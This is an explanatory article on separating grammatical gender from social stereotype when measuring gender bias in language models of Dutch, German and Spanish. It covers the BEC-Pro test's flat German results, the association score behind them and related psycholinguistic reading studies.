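# Separating Grammatical Gender from Social Stereotype in Language Models of Gendered Languages

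## Grammatical gender, job titles and stereotypes in Dutch, German and Spanish

The Dutch sentences *De vrouw is een directeur* and *De vrouw is een directrice* both mean "The woman is a director". The articles don't show the person's gender, because *de* ("the") is used for both men and women and *een* ("a") has only one form. *Vrouw* ("woman") shows it in both sentences, and *directrice* also shows it in the second, because it means a female director. *Directeur* can refer to a man or a woman, although more directors are men than women, according to Dutch labour statistics, and a reader may well picture a man.

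Language models link many job titles to women or to men. The link between *directrice* and women is correct because the word means a female director. A link between *directeur* and men may come from what society expects of directors, from how Dutch writers use the word, or from both. English seldom raises this problem because titles such as *plumber* and *nurse* have one form for everybody. In Dutch, German and Spanish, a title's form can carry gender while people also hold expectations about the job, so measuring the effect of those expectations requires keeping the form constant.

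### Two kinds of gender and several kinds of title

Grammatical gender is the class to which a noun belongs. Articles, adjectives and pronouns take the form that matches this class, which linguists call agreement. The German noun *Park* is masculine and takes the article *der*, although nothing about parks is male. The gender of a noun for a person usually matches the person's gender, but *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is neuter.

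Referential gender is the gender of the person a word refers to in a given sentence. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the German *die Person*, which is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone. When *die Person* correctly refers to a man, its grammatical gender is feminine and its referential gender is male.

A feminine-marked form is a job title whose ending shows that the person is a woman, such as Dutch *directrice* ("director"), German *Ärztin* ("doctor") or Spanish *abogada* ("lawyer"). The corresponding unmarked forms, *directeur*, *Arzt* and *abogado*, are historically masculine. Linguists call their use for people of any gender the generic masculine. *The Role of Grammatical Gender and Gender Stereotypes in Noun Processing* (Chalyvidou and Weber, 2025) gives a German example: *die Sängerin* ("singer")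 can refer only to a woman, while *der Sänger* can refer to a man or, in principle, to a singer of any gender, most easily in the plural.

*Gezocht* (de Caluwe and van Santen, 2001) tests whether a Dutch job title can refer to a woman, a man or both by putting it into "Ellen de Vries is X" and "Hugo de Vries is X". De Caluwe and van Santen wrote this guide to job titles for the Dutch Language Union, the joint language body of the Netherlands and Flanders. Almost every title without a feminine ending fits Ellen; the guide finds only about twenty that do not, including *koning* ("king"). No feminine-marked title fits Hugo, and everyone finds *Hugo is psychologe* bad Dutch. A model that takes *psychologe* to mean a man is therefore making a language error, but it is not an error to take *psycholoog* to mean a woman.

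The guide's short list of exclusively male words includes *verpleger* ("nurse"), which complicates test design. The word looks like an ordinary unmarked form, but it is newer than *verpleegster*. Dutch speakers introduced it when men entered the job, and they use *verpleegkundige* for nurses of any gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) nevertheless treats *verpleger* as neutral and uses *De vrouw is een verpleger* as a normal sentence. If the 2001 judgement still holds for most speakers, a model that interprets *verpleger* as male is following Dutch usage, even though the stereotype is that nurses are women.

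Some nouns have no feminine-marked counterpart. A common-gender noun has one form for men and women, and the article shows which is meant, as in Spanish *el dentista* and *la dentista*. Chalyvidou and Weber mention *astronauta*, which has the typically feminine ending *-a* but applies equally to men. An epicene noun has one form and one fixed grammatical gender, whoever it refers to. German *die Person* is always feminine and *der Mensch* ("the human being") always masculine, and pronouns agree with the noun. Dutch has *leerkracht* ("teacher", literally "teaching force") as an alternative to *leraar* and *lerares*.

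Dutch grammars also use the term "common gender" for the whole class of nouns that take *de*, including the words for "table" and "door". This class is a grammatical gender and has little connection to common-gender nouns such as *dentista*.

### German, Spanish and Dutch side by side

How much of a phrase changes when a woman takes a man's place depends on the language.

| | German | Spanish | Dutch |
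|---|---|---|---|
| a good teacher (man) | ein guter Lehrer | un buen profesor | een goede leraar |
| a good teacher (woman) | eine gute Lehrerin | una buena profesora | een goede lerares |
| a high tower | ein hoher Turm | una torre alta | een hoge toren |
| a high wall | eine hohe Mauer | un muro alto | een hoge muur |

In German and Spanish, all three words change with the teacher's gender, while in Dutch only the title changes. The word for "tower" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, and the word for "wall" is the reverse. The Dutch phrases for the two show no gender difference.

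German has three genders, and a noun's gender shows throughout the sentence. Mortelmans (2008), in *Zij is een power-feminist*, compares German with Dutch using the linguist Luise Pusch's complaint about her passport, which read *Der Inhaber dieses Passes ist Deutscher* ("The holder of this passport is German"). *Deutscher* is masculine, and the feminine form is *Deutsche*. But *Deutsche* clashes with the masculine *der Inhaber*, which therefore has to become *die Inhaberin*. Mortelmans observes that a word-for-word Dutch version, *De houder van dit paspoort is Duitse*, sounds much less wrong. The two languages also differ in this way with pronouns. Dutch allows *de arts en haar kinderen* ("the doctor and her children"), but in German *der Arzt und ihre Kinder* is ungrammatical if the children are the doctor's.

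German speakers can make nearly any job title feminine by adding *-in*. Daniel Elmiger explains how the forms are built in a chapter of *Language and Gender* by Fagard, Gil and colleagues (2025): *Arbeiter* ("worker") becomes *Arbeiterin*, and *Arzt* ("doctor") becomes *Ärztin*, with a change of vowel. A few titles inflect like adjectives instead, so a male employee is *ein Angestellter* and a female employee is *eine Angestellte*.

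Every Spanish noun is either masculine or feminine, including nouns for objects. Many nouns show their gender in the ending, *-o* for masculine and *-a* for feminine, as in *el carpintero* ("the carpenter") and *la enfermera* ("the nurse"). Others, such as *coche* ("car"), do not. *Torre* ("tower") and *abogada* ("female lawyer") both go with *la* and with adjectives ending in *-a*, so they appear in partly the same contexts. A program that learns from those contexts will pick up something in *torre* that looks like femaleness but is only grammatical agreement.

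Dutch falls between German and English. Its articles distinguish *de*-words from *het*-words (*de man*, *de vrouw*, *het ding*, "the thing"), but not masculine from feminine. Reference grammars still class *deur* ("door") as feminine and *muur* ("wall") as masculine, but according to Mortelmans this distinction is fading, especially in the north, where speakers treat most *de*-words for things as masculine. In the south, where the dialects have three genders, speakers still refer to some of these things as "she". When referring to people, Dutch still marks the difference in pronouns and the endings of titles.

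A 1985 article in the magazine De Gids lists seven feminine endings for Dutch job titles, where German has one. They include *-ster* (*arbeidster*, "worker"), *-e* (*docente*, "lecturer"), *-es* (*lerares*), *-in* (*kokkin*, "cook") and *-trice* (*redactrice*, "editor"). Mortelmans reports that Dutch speakers now form new feminine titles mainly with *-e* and *-ster*, and to some extent with *-trice*; *-es* and *-in* remain in existing words. Many titles, such as *rechter* ("judge") and *manager*, cannot take a feminine form.

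### Which form Dutch speakers choose

Where both forms exist, Dutch speakers have argued since the 1970s about which to use for a woman. Some want women to be visible in the language, while others hold that gender should play no part in naming someone's work. The historian Annie Romein-Verschoor compared the word *historica* to a bit of coal between the teeth when eating currant bread. The governments declined to settle the question in 1996. The Dutch Language Union's 2022 advice still leaves the choice to the writer (Ooms, 2023, *Why the Final Word on Gender and Language Is Not Yet Said*), though the newspaper *de Volkskrant* has its staff choose a neutral form where they can.

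Overall, the unmarked form is becoming more common. Klein and colleagues describe the trend as strongest for prestigious jobs such as *advocaat* ("lawyer"), where feminine forms exist but speakers tend to avoid them. The trend is uneven, though. Mortelmans searched Google for the Dutch politician Rita Verdonk and found 52 hits with the feminine *politica* before her name and 11 with *politicus*. Mortelmans also had no doubt that feminine titles had multiplied since the 1970s. This is compatible with the overall trend, since a language can gain many feminine titles while its speakers become less inclined to use them.

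Usage also varies by region. Klein and colleagues cite a 2023 corpus study by Boudewijn, which found that Flemish speakers use forms such as *advocate* and *chirurge* ("surgeon") more than speakers in the Netherlands do and find them more acceptable. Machteld Meulleman's chapter in Fagard and colleagues examines a small sample, about 44,000 words of newspaper reporting on women's football from late 2021. Journalists in both countries wrote *speelster* rather than *speler* for "player" more than four times out of five. For technical terms in the singular, such as "defender" or "top scorer", the Belgian papers mostly used feminine forms, while the Dutch papers used many more masculine ones. Some articles mixed the two, as when *De Telegraaf* called the same footballer *speelster* in a headline and *speler* in the text below it. Headline writers have a reason to prefer the feminine, since it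 shows immediately that the story is about women's football, so these proportions may not apply to lawyers or plumbers.

Masculine and feminine job titles can also differ in prestige. Klein and colleagues note that many feminine forms, including *directrice* and *secretaresse*, can sound belittling. *Secretaresse* also names a different job. A *secretaris* may be the secretary of a board or a government body, while a *secretaresse* does office work, so Ooms treats the two as different professions. De Caluwe and van Santen found vacancies for a *secretaresse (m/v)*, "male or female", but a man who got the job would be called *secretaresse* only as a joke. Swapping *secretaris* for *secretaresse* in a test sentence therefore changes the job and its prestige as well as the gender marking.

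### What a language model learns

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In basic training, a program repeatedly takes a piece of real text with a word missing, computes how probable each word in its vocabulary is in that place, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. Without a grammar book or dictionary, the model learns that *een* comes before a noun, that *Ärztin* as the subject of a sentence takes *die* rather than *der*, and that *loodgieter* ("plumber") appears more often with *hij* ("he") than with *zij* ("she"). Because it learns grammatical rules and social patterns through the same process, they are hard to separate afterwards.

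An unmarked form can also lean male because of writers' habits, quite apart from any stereotype about the job. In a corpus of 38 million words, de Caluwe and van Santen found *psychologe* 20 times, always for a woman. *Psycholoog* occurred 99 times, 45 times for a man, 4 times for a woman, and 50 times with no clear gender. Writers had used the feminine form for most of the women, so *psycholoog* referred to a man in 45 of the 49 cases where the gender was clear. A model could learn from such text that a *psycholoog* is male even if half of all psychologists were women. The leaning was weaker for *eregast* ("guest of honour"), which referred to 10 men and 7 women, although the feminine form *eregaste* exists.

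A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the Dutch model that Klein and colleagues built. Each list is a position in a space, where words that occur in similar surroundings lie close together. Older systems gave each word a single fixed position, so Dutch *haar* had the same position whether it meant "her" or "hair". Newer models also begin with a fixed list, but they pass it through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other words in the sentence. The resulting list is called a contextual word representation, and for *haar* it differs between a sentence about a coat and one about a barber. In *De vrouw is een directeur*, the representation of *directeur* can therefore reflect that the sentence is about a woman, but measurements showed that in the Dutch model it often did not. The measurements use a gender direction, a line through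 the space along which words for women and words for men separate.

Language models differ in which surrounding words they can use to represent a word. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is a masked model. It is trained to guess hidden words in a text from the words on both sides, and people use its representations to search and sort documents. The models behind chatbots generate text by predicting the next word from the words before it, and each word's representation can usually draw only on the words to its left. Word order therefore matters in gender tests. In *De directeur is een vrouw* ("The director is a woman"), BERT can use *vrouw* when it computes the representation of *directeur*. A left-to-right model cannot, because *vrouw* comes later, so a male reading of *directeur* at that point would not show that the model failed to use information it had.

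### Why the source of an association matters

A German model that associates *Ingenieurin* ("female engineer") with women is using the word correctly. Training that association away might produce a model that writes *ein Ingenieurin*, which is ungrammatical. A test that counts every such association as bias will show more bias in German than in English because of the ending *-in* alone, as happened when researchers applied an English bias test to German.

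A different problem arises when the text states that a woman is a plumber and the model treats her as a man. Dutch grammar does not require this, since *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") is correct. A translation may then refer to her as "he", or a summary may describe a man who is not in the text. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, distinguish representational harm, in which a model depicts a group unfairly, from allocational harm, in which a system distributes opportunities unfairly. Software that ranked a woman lower for a plumbing job because it associated plumbers with men would cause allocational harm. For languages other than English, such harm is so far more a reasonable concern than a finding, since all 106 studies in their survey dealt with representational harm.

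Overriding a stated fact also differs from guessing when the text states none. Gnadt and colleagues asked eight models questions in German about pairs of people, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. In one example, the text said only that both had missed a lot of work, and the question was whose job was suffering because of family obligations. The right answer was that one cannot tell. When the models named someone anyway, all eight leaned towards the stereotype, though they leaned less when the text supplied the answer. A test of job titles has to separate these situations, because a model can rely on a stereotype when the text gives no information and still follow the words *de vrouw* when they are there.

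## Why a bias test made for English fails in German

A bias test that works on English job titles can give nearly the same score for every kind of job when translated into German. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) measured how strongly BERT associates women and men with 60 jobs. The English scores tracked the proportions of women and men in each job in the United States, but the German scores hardly differed between jobs held mostly by women and jobs held mostly by men.

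### The sentences

Bartl and colleagues used 2019 US employment figures to choose 60 jobs. They took the 20 with the highest share of women (88.3% to 98.7%, such as kindergarten teacher and secretary), the 20 with the lowest (0.7% to 3.3%, such as roofer and plumber) and 20 with a roughly even split (48.5% to 53.3%, such as photographer and judge). They then wrote five sentence patterns with slots for a person and a job, including "X is a Y", "X works as a Y" and "X wants to become a Y". Nine female and nine male person words, among them *he*, *my son* and *my mother*, fill the first slot. All the combinations together make 5,400 sentences.

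The collection, called BEC-Pro (Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions), has a German version of the same size. Each English job title has a masculine and a feminine form in the German version, such as *Klempner* and *Klempnerin* for *plumber*, and each sentence uses the form that matches its person word. English uses the same title in "my mother, the firefighter" and "my father, the firefighter", but in German the mother is *die Feuerwehrfrau* and the father is *der Feuerwehrmann*.

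### The association score

The score comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. It makes use of BERT's ability to guess hidden words. For "She is a plumber", the calculation goes like this:

1. Hide the person word, leaving "… is a plumber", and take the probability that BERT gives to *she* in the gap.
2. Hide the job as well, leaving "… is a …", and take the probability of *she* again. This second number is the prior, the probability of *she* when BERT has no information about the job.
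3. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the natural logarithm.

The logarithm is positive if the job made *she* more likely, negative if the job made it less likely, and zero if the job made no difference. With invented numbers:

| | *he* | *she* |
|---|---|---|
| "… is a plumber" | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| "… is a …" (prior) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| ratio | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| association score | 0.41 | −0.92 |

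Subtracting one score from the other gives the bias for this job, here 1.33 in favour of *he*.

Kurita and colleagues divide by the prior because BERT may give *he* a higher probability than *she* in a sentence of this form whatever the job is, and they wanted to measure only the job's effect. But a score of zero doesn't mean that BERT treats women and men equally. If *photographer* left both probabilities at their priors, both scores would be zero, although *he* would still be more than twice as likely as *she*.

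The score worked for English. Kurita and colleagues tested it on five associations that psychologists had already found in people, such as men with careers and women with family. They counted an association as detected only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time. The new score detected all five in BERT, while an older method, which compares the positions of words in the model's space, detected none.

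### The results in the two languages

Each number below is an average over 900 sentences.

| Jobs | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| evenly split | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English columns show the pattern a bias test should produce. Female words become more likely next to jobs done mostly by women and less likely next to jobs done mostly by men, and male words do the opposite. The middle row is the most informative, because women hold about half of these jobs and BERT still lowers the probability of female words. Bartl and colleagues conclude that English BERT has learned more than the employment figures and treats workers as male by default.

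That English result has held up. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, repeated it with a statistical method that allows for differences between sentence patterns and between jobs, and gives more weight to sentences that BERT scores as more natural. Male words led by 0.41 in evenly split jobs (originally 0.40) and by 1.00 in mostly male jobs (originally 0.99). Female words led by 0.83 in mostly female jobs, which is smaller than the original 1.18 but still clear.

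In German, every average is positive and the three rows are almost identical. Female words score higher than male words by 0.71 in mostly female jobs, 0.78 in evenly split jobs and 0.68 in mostly male jobs. Bartl and colleagues concluded that the German scores do not capture social bias. If they did, German BERT would, implausibly, associate women with plumbing about as strongly as with nursing, and associate both jobs more strongly with women than with men.

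### Form and person always changed together

The English comparison uses the same job title, *plumber*, with both pronouns, so a difference between *he* and *she* has to come from what BERT associates with plumbers. The German comparison pairs *er* ("he") with *Klempner* and *sie* ("she") with *Klempnerin*. The person's gender and the form of the title change together in every pair, and no sentence in the corpus puts a woman next to *Klempner*. A high score for *sie* could therefore come from the job, from the ending *-in*, or from both, and averaging over such sentences cannot separate them. Removing this confound requires a crossed design, in which the person's gender and the form of the title vary independently.

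It might seem that the German test should still have worked. If the ending adds the same amount to the score for every job, then the differences between jobs ought to remain visible on top of it. But a probability cannot rise above 1, and the ending may use up most of the available room. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior is 0.30 for *er* and 0.10 for *sie*:

| Visible title | Person word | Probability | Score |
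|---|---|---|---|
| *Klempner* (plumber) | *er* | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| *Klempnerin* | *sie* | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| *Krankenpfleger* (nurse) | *er* | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| *Krankenpflegerin* | *sie* | 0.85 | 2.14 |

This imaginary model could encode a strong stereotype about plumbers and nurses. But once the ending is given, the stereotype has little effect on the model's predictions, so the scores barely vary.

Sentences with *meine Mutter* ("my mother") have a further problem. Bartl and colleagues hid only the person word and left the word before it in place. English *my* is the same before *mother* and *father*, but *meine* shows that a feminine noun follows. In *Meine … ist Klempnerin* ("My … is a plumber"), *Mutter* therefore competes with *Schwester* ("sister") and *Tante* ("aunt") but hardly at all with *Vater* ("father"). Even a model that strongly associated plumbers with men would have few male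 words to choose from.

So the flat result doesn't show that German BERT was free of stereotypes, and other evidence suggests that a model of this kind has them. *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings* (Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) tested a different German BERT with word lists instead of job titles. That model associated women and men with different university subjects, linked gender to rationality and emotionality, and placed hobbies such as baking, art and ballet closer to women. Grammar could contribute to the hobby result, since *Kunst* ("art") is a feminine noun, but agreement alone wouldn't produce it, because *Backen* ("baking") and *Ballett* are neuter. The same model showed no significant bias on two lists that set mathematics and science against the arts. These findings are only indirect evidence about the model that Bartl and colleagues used.

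### Does the ending explain the higher female scores?

Female words scored higher than male words in all three German groups. Bartl and colleagues attribute this to the feminine ending. *Klempnerin* can only refer to a woman, while the unmarked *Klempner* can refer to anyone, so the feminine title gives BERT more information about the person and the female word's score rises more. They add that the masculine title also carries grammatical gender, which would explain why male words have positive scores in all three groups.

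The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. In the invented German table, *Klempner* and *Klempnerin* predict their pronouns equally well, each with a probability of 0.80. *Sie* scores far above *er* only because its prior probability was lower. If German BERT, like English BERT, favours male words by default, some of the real gap could arise the same way. The paper reports only the scores, not the two probabilities behind each one, so readers can't work out how much of the gap this explains.

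Two of the 60 pairs in the job list allow a small check of whether the extra information in *-in* causes the gap. *Feuerwehrmann* and *Feuerwehrfrau* ("fireman" and "firewoman") both state the person's gender outright, as do *Versicherungskaufmann* and *Versicherungskauffrau* ("insurance salesman" and "saleswoman"). If the extra information is the cause, the gap should shrink for these pairs. Two pairs are too few to settle the matter, but a new test could include many more.

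The positive scores for male words may also have a cause largely unrelated to gender. German omits the article in *Mein Vater ist Klempner* ("My father is a plumber"). With both words hidden, only *Mein … ist …* remains, and *Mein Name ist* ("My name is") is a very likely completion. Once *Klempner* is visible, the first gap has to be a person, so *Vater* and *Sohn* ("son") become more likely. The English pattern keeps *is a*, which narrows the possibilities even when both words are hidden. The missing article would therefore raise German scores for women and men alike, whatever the ending of the job title.

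Another complication is that feminine job titles can be rare, as Bartl and colleagues warn. The score measures the probability of *sie*, not of the title, so a rare title can affect it only indirectly. BERT's training text may have contained very few examples of *Bergbaumaschinentechnikerin*, a woman who works with mining machines, so the model could have learned little about who does the job. The familiar ending *-in* would then be the best clue to the pronoun. Rare titles would therefore shrink the differences in score between jobs, even in a model with strong gender stereotypes about jobs with common titles.

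Finally, the job groups in the German sentences are based on American statistics. Germans may have different expectations about these jobs, and in several cases the translation names a different job. A phlebotomist draws blood, but the German list has *Phlebologe*, a doctor who specialises in veins. The medical records technician became a *Medizintechniker*, who works on medical equipment. Both titles are in the mostly female group because of US figures for the English job. Errors like these make the groups less distinct, so they too could make a real stereotype harder to detect. But they can't be the main reason for the flat result, since most of the translations are correct, such as *Sekretärin* and *Dachdecker* ("roofer").

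### What later researchers did with the test

Later studies have reused the English half of BEC-Pro. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) includes its sentence patterns in a comparison of bias measures, and *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) uses all 5,400 English sentences. Shrestha and colleagues also considered only the English results.

The German half seems to have had no such successor. Bartl and colleagues reduced bias in English BERT by retraining it on text with the genders swapped, but they did not try this in German. In *The association of gender bias with BERT*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Bartl (2021) explains that grammatical gender made it impossible to measure the bias in German, so there was no way to tell whether retraining would help.

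Researchers have since repaired parts of the test in other settings. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) avoided the American labels by classifying German job titles according to German employment figures. *Managerin*, for instance, counts as anti-stereotypical because 77% of people in German management are men. The labels are still rough, because one person assigned them, the official categories are broad, and any job with more than 50% women counts as female, whereas BEC-Pro's female group starts at 88.3%. Kappl's sentences test translation out of German, so they don't show what the 2020 experiment would have found with better labels. *GRUFF* (2026) comes closer to the original question by measuring how often models choose a pronoun that matches the occupation's stereotype instead of the gender shown by the article and noun.

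Another approach is to avoid gendered titles. Gamboa and colleagues report that researchers adapting an English test to French reworded sentences to need fewer gendered endings, because swapping a man for a woman otherwise changed too much of the sentence. Gnadt and colleagues took a similar approach in German, asking models to describe, for example, *eine fiktive Person* ("a fictional person") who works on a building site, and using *Mensch* ("human being") in other prompts. This gave them a measure of stereotyping in German, which BEC-Pro could not provide. Among the descriptions with a recognisable gender, between 58% and 68% matched the stereotype, depending on the model, whereas an unbiased model would be near 50%.

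Even so, grammar affected the results. When the prompts contained no stereotype, GPT-4o mini described someone whose gender matched the noun's grammatical gender 80% of the time. It tended to describe a woman for the feminine *Person* and a man for the masculine *Mensch*. Claude 3 Haiku's descriptions matched only 53% of the time, but it described a woman in 93% of cases, so the noun could make little difference.

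## How human readers weigh grammar against stereotype

By 1996 psychologists were varying grammar and stereotype separately in experiments on human readers. The German half of BEC-Pro did not separate the two, so the older experiments provide a design for testing models. They also provide a baseline, since it makes little sense to fault a model for difficulty with sentences that also slow human readers down.

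### Varying the stereotype

Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008), in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, gave speakers of English, French and German a sentence about a group of people with the same job, followed by a sentence that mentioned either women or men, such as "one of the women". Participants judged whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first, and the researchers timed their answers. Some of the jobs were ones that people associate with women, such as beautician, and others were ones they associate with men, such as mechanic. In French and German the job title was always a masculine plural, the form that writers use for mixed groups.

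In English, readers' answers followed the stereotypes. In French and German, the stereotypes made no difference, and readers accepted "men" more often and faster than "women". According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the study, readers were slower to accept "women" even for dressmakers and beauticians. The German definite article can't explain this male bias, because the plural *die* is identical to the feminine singular *die*. The bias must come from the noun or from what readers have learned about how people use it.

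Comparing languages also means comparing different people, who may have different ideas about jobs. To avoid this problem, Sato, Gygax and Gabriel (2013), in *Gender inferences*, tested people who spoke both French and English. They tended to assume the people described were men when reading French, and followed the stereotypes when reading English. The less proficient they were in their second language, the more they carried over the pattern of their first. A difference between two societies wouldn't make the same readers shift between languages, so the language itself must contribute.

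### Varying the form

Gygax and colleagues kept the grammatical form of the role nouns constant. Misersky, Majid and Snijders (2018) varied it in *Grammatical Gender in German Influences How Role-Nouns Are Interpreted*, using 156 German nouns that people in an earlier rating study had placed near the middle of a scale from male to female. Each sentence introduced a group with a masculine plural such as *Studenten* ("students") or a feminine one such as *Studentinnen*, and later mentioned "some of the men" or "some of the women". In one example, the students went to the canteen because some of the women were hungry.

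The participants only had to read and answer an occasional comprehension question. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical response to the word *Männer* ("men") or *Frauen* ("women"). The table gives the average response, in microvolts (millionths of a volt), of 20 readers between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared.

| Earlier noun | *Männer* | *Frauen* |
|---|---|---|
| *Studenten* (masculine) | 1.23 | 1.19 |
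| *Studentinnen* (feminine) | 2.30 | 1.18 |

Readers responded to *Frauen* the same way after *Studenten* as after *Studentinnen*, and only *Männer* after *Studentinnen* drew a different response. At this stage, readers seem to have treated women as possible members of a group of *Studenten*.

The pattern changed between 500 and 800 milliseconds, when both kinds of mismatch drew a more positive response than the matches, 2.09 microvolts against 1.07. A late positive wave like this is called a P600, and it typically follows a grammatical error or other difficulty fitting a word into the sentence. Misersky and colleagues found no difference in size between the responses to the two mismatches and concluded that readers are biased towards a male interpretation of the masculine. The late effect was barely statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about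 4% of the time. The study had only 20 readers, so finding no difference is weak evidence that readers have as much trouble with "women" after *Studenten* as with "men" after *Studentinnen*.

### Varying both in Spanish

Spanish allows a fuller test because the article and the ending can each match or contradict the stereotype. Carreiras, Garnham and colleagues (1996), in *The use of stereotypical gender information in constructing a mental model*, timed people as they read short texts at their own pace. In the English experiment, the first sentence introduced someone such as a doctor or a nurse, and the last sentence contained *he* or *she*. People read the last sentence more slowly when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype.

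In three Spanish experiments, the article *el* or *la* marked the person's gender at the start. Readers slowed down at the first sentence if the article contradicted the stereotype, but the difference had gone by the last sentence, and the later pronoun caused no further difficulty. This is what one would expect if readers had accepted the gender marked by the article.

*Stereotypes override grammar* (Molinaro, Su and Carreiras, 2016), a later Spanish study, appears to contradict this. It used the 40 most male-typed and 40 most female-typed nouns from a list of 328 that 64 people had rated. The experiment crossed stereotype with agreement, as with *minero* ("miner") below, and recorded 24 readers' brain responses to the noun. The figures are differences, in microvolts, from the response to the ordinary phrase *los mineros*. A negative wave around 400 milliseconds, the N400, usually indicates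 difficulty with a word's meaning.

| Phrase type | Ending fits stereotype | Article agrees with noun | 300–600 ms | 600–850 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *las mineras* | no | yes | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| *las mineros* | yes | no | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| *los mineras* | no | no | −0.83 | −0.25 |

Only the first of these phrases is correct Spanish, yet it initially disturbed readers as much as the two errors did, and the effect lasted longer. The last two differences in the right-hand column are small enough to be chance. The errors also did not produce the P600 that grammatical errors normally produce.

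The stereotype effect might instead arise because *mineras* is a rarer word than *mineros*. Molinaro and colleagues checked this by analyzing female-typed jobs separately, where the unexpected masculine forms were no rarer than the expected feminine ones. The effect there was, if anything, slightly larger (0.86 microvolts, against 0.68 for male-typed jobs). They were less sure about the grammatical errors, and suggested that reading so many nouns for people in one sitting may have changed how readers responded to them.

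"Override" is still too strong a word for this result, because nobody asked the readers whether the *mineras* were women, and a reader can find a phrase surprising and understand it correctly. Interpreted this way, the result is consistent with the 1996 study: the stereotype causes difficulty at the noun, but the article still determines who the sentence is about.

The newest Spanish experiments have many more participants than earlier ones but find less evidence of an effect. In *The gender puzzle in Spanish*, Zunino and Stetie (2026) crossed stereotype and gender ending in 40 sentences that began with phrases like *los carniceros* or *las carniceras* ("the butchers"). They found no significant effect in 286 Argentine readers who read the sentences word by word. They then gave 140 people a harder task, called a maze, in which readers repeatedly choose between the real next word and an invented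 one. This time people took roughly 15% longer over feminine forms of male-typed jobs, such as *camioneras* ("truck drivers"), than over the masculine forms. For female-typed jobs, the ending made no significant difference. Their earlier experiment, *Stereotypes and Gender Morphology in Role Names*, had found an early effect of stereotypes using ordinary reading times, so the null result may not be conclusive.

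One explanation for the lopsided result has little to do with attitudes to male nurses. *Las camioneras* can only be women, so the phrase contradicts the stereotype, whereas *los enfermeros* ("the nurses") may be a mixed group and need not contradict anything. Zunino and Stetie raise this double use of the masculine. Rarity could also explain the result, since Molinaro and colleagues found the feminine forms of male-typed titles to be much less common than the masculine ones, and people are slower to tell rare words from invented ones.

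People's considered judgements are lopsided too. Zunino, Gagliardi and colleagues (2026), in *Female truck drivers and male babysitters?*, asked Spanish and Italian speakers how acceptable they found phrases naming people in jobs. Speakers of both languages accepted men in roles associated with women more easily than women in roles associated with men.

Grammatical gender influences readers more when no strong stereotype competes with it, at least in words for objects. In a study reported in 2025, 550 people in Argentina, Chile and Spain rated 90 Spanish nouns for objects by how closely they associated them with women or men. Among neutral objects, participants associated those with feminine nouns, such as *bufanda* ("scarf"), more closely with women. Masculine nouns had a clear effect only in Spain. For strongly stereotyped objects, such as *corbata* ("tie", a feminine noun), the ratings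 mainly followed the stereotype. Objects, unlike people, have no gender for a noun to indicate, so the result may not extend to job titles.

### Why the tasks give different answers

Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks rather than the languages. *On the Semantic Content of Grammatical Gender* reports two German experiments with opposite results. People rated sentences as less correct and customary when a feminine title was followed by a man than when a masculine title was followed by a woman. In the reading-time experiment, readers slowed down more when a masculine title was followed by a woman.

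Both results make sense because the two tasks measure different things. Readers rate a sentence after finishing it, and the rating records whether the combination is allowed. German grammar allows calling women *Studenten* but not calling men *Studentinnen*. Reading times measure effort during reading, including any revision of a first guess. If readers of *Studenten* first picture men, they slow down when the sentence mentions women, even though they later judge it correct. The decision task used by Gygax and colleagues falls in between, because it records both a judgment and the time taken to reach it.

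Brain responses show when the difficulty arises without requiring the reader to decide anything, but they don't show what the reader ended up believing. Tasks in which people supply a name, a drawing or a description measure who comes to mind first. A person who thinks of a man first may still be quite willing to accept a woman.

### How male is the generic masculine?

In a study first circulated as *There is no generic masculine in French and German*, Gygax and colleagues argue that readers take the masculine to mean men, though it may be meant for everyone. *Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* describes a French experiment with a similar result. People saw pairs such as "aunt" and *infirmiers* (masculine "nurses") and had to decide whether the first person could belong to the second group. They said yes more often, and faster, when the relative was a man.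 The experimenters concluded that readers reach the generic meaning only with effort.

In five French studies that didn't ask about women and men directly, Brauer and Landry (2008) found that people thought of fewer women after masculine wording than after neutral wording. Adults named possible prime ministers, listed their heroes and favourite singers, or described a typical member of an occupation, and schoolchildren drew someone at work. In the fifth study, people read about a conference and, two hours later, "recalled" what share of those attending were women, although the text hadn't mentioned it. The neutral wording was, for example, the double form *les avocats/avocates* ("lawyers"), which mentions women outright. The studies therefore show that people think of women more when the wording names them, but leave open how strongly the masculine by itself suggests men.

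Other results count against the strongest version of the claim. In the German brain-response study, readers showed no early difficulty when a masculine noun was followed by a reference to women. Gygax and colleagues found no effect of stereotype in German, but Misersky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the stereotype of the job did affect how readers' brains responded to "these women" and "these men". Experiments may also exaggerate how readily people read masculine forms as male. In *Can a Group of Musicians be Composed of Women?*, a French study, Gygax and Gabriel suggest that seeing feminine forms in the same session makes this reading more likely. Misersky and colleagues mixed the two forms on purpose, because people meet both in daily life.

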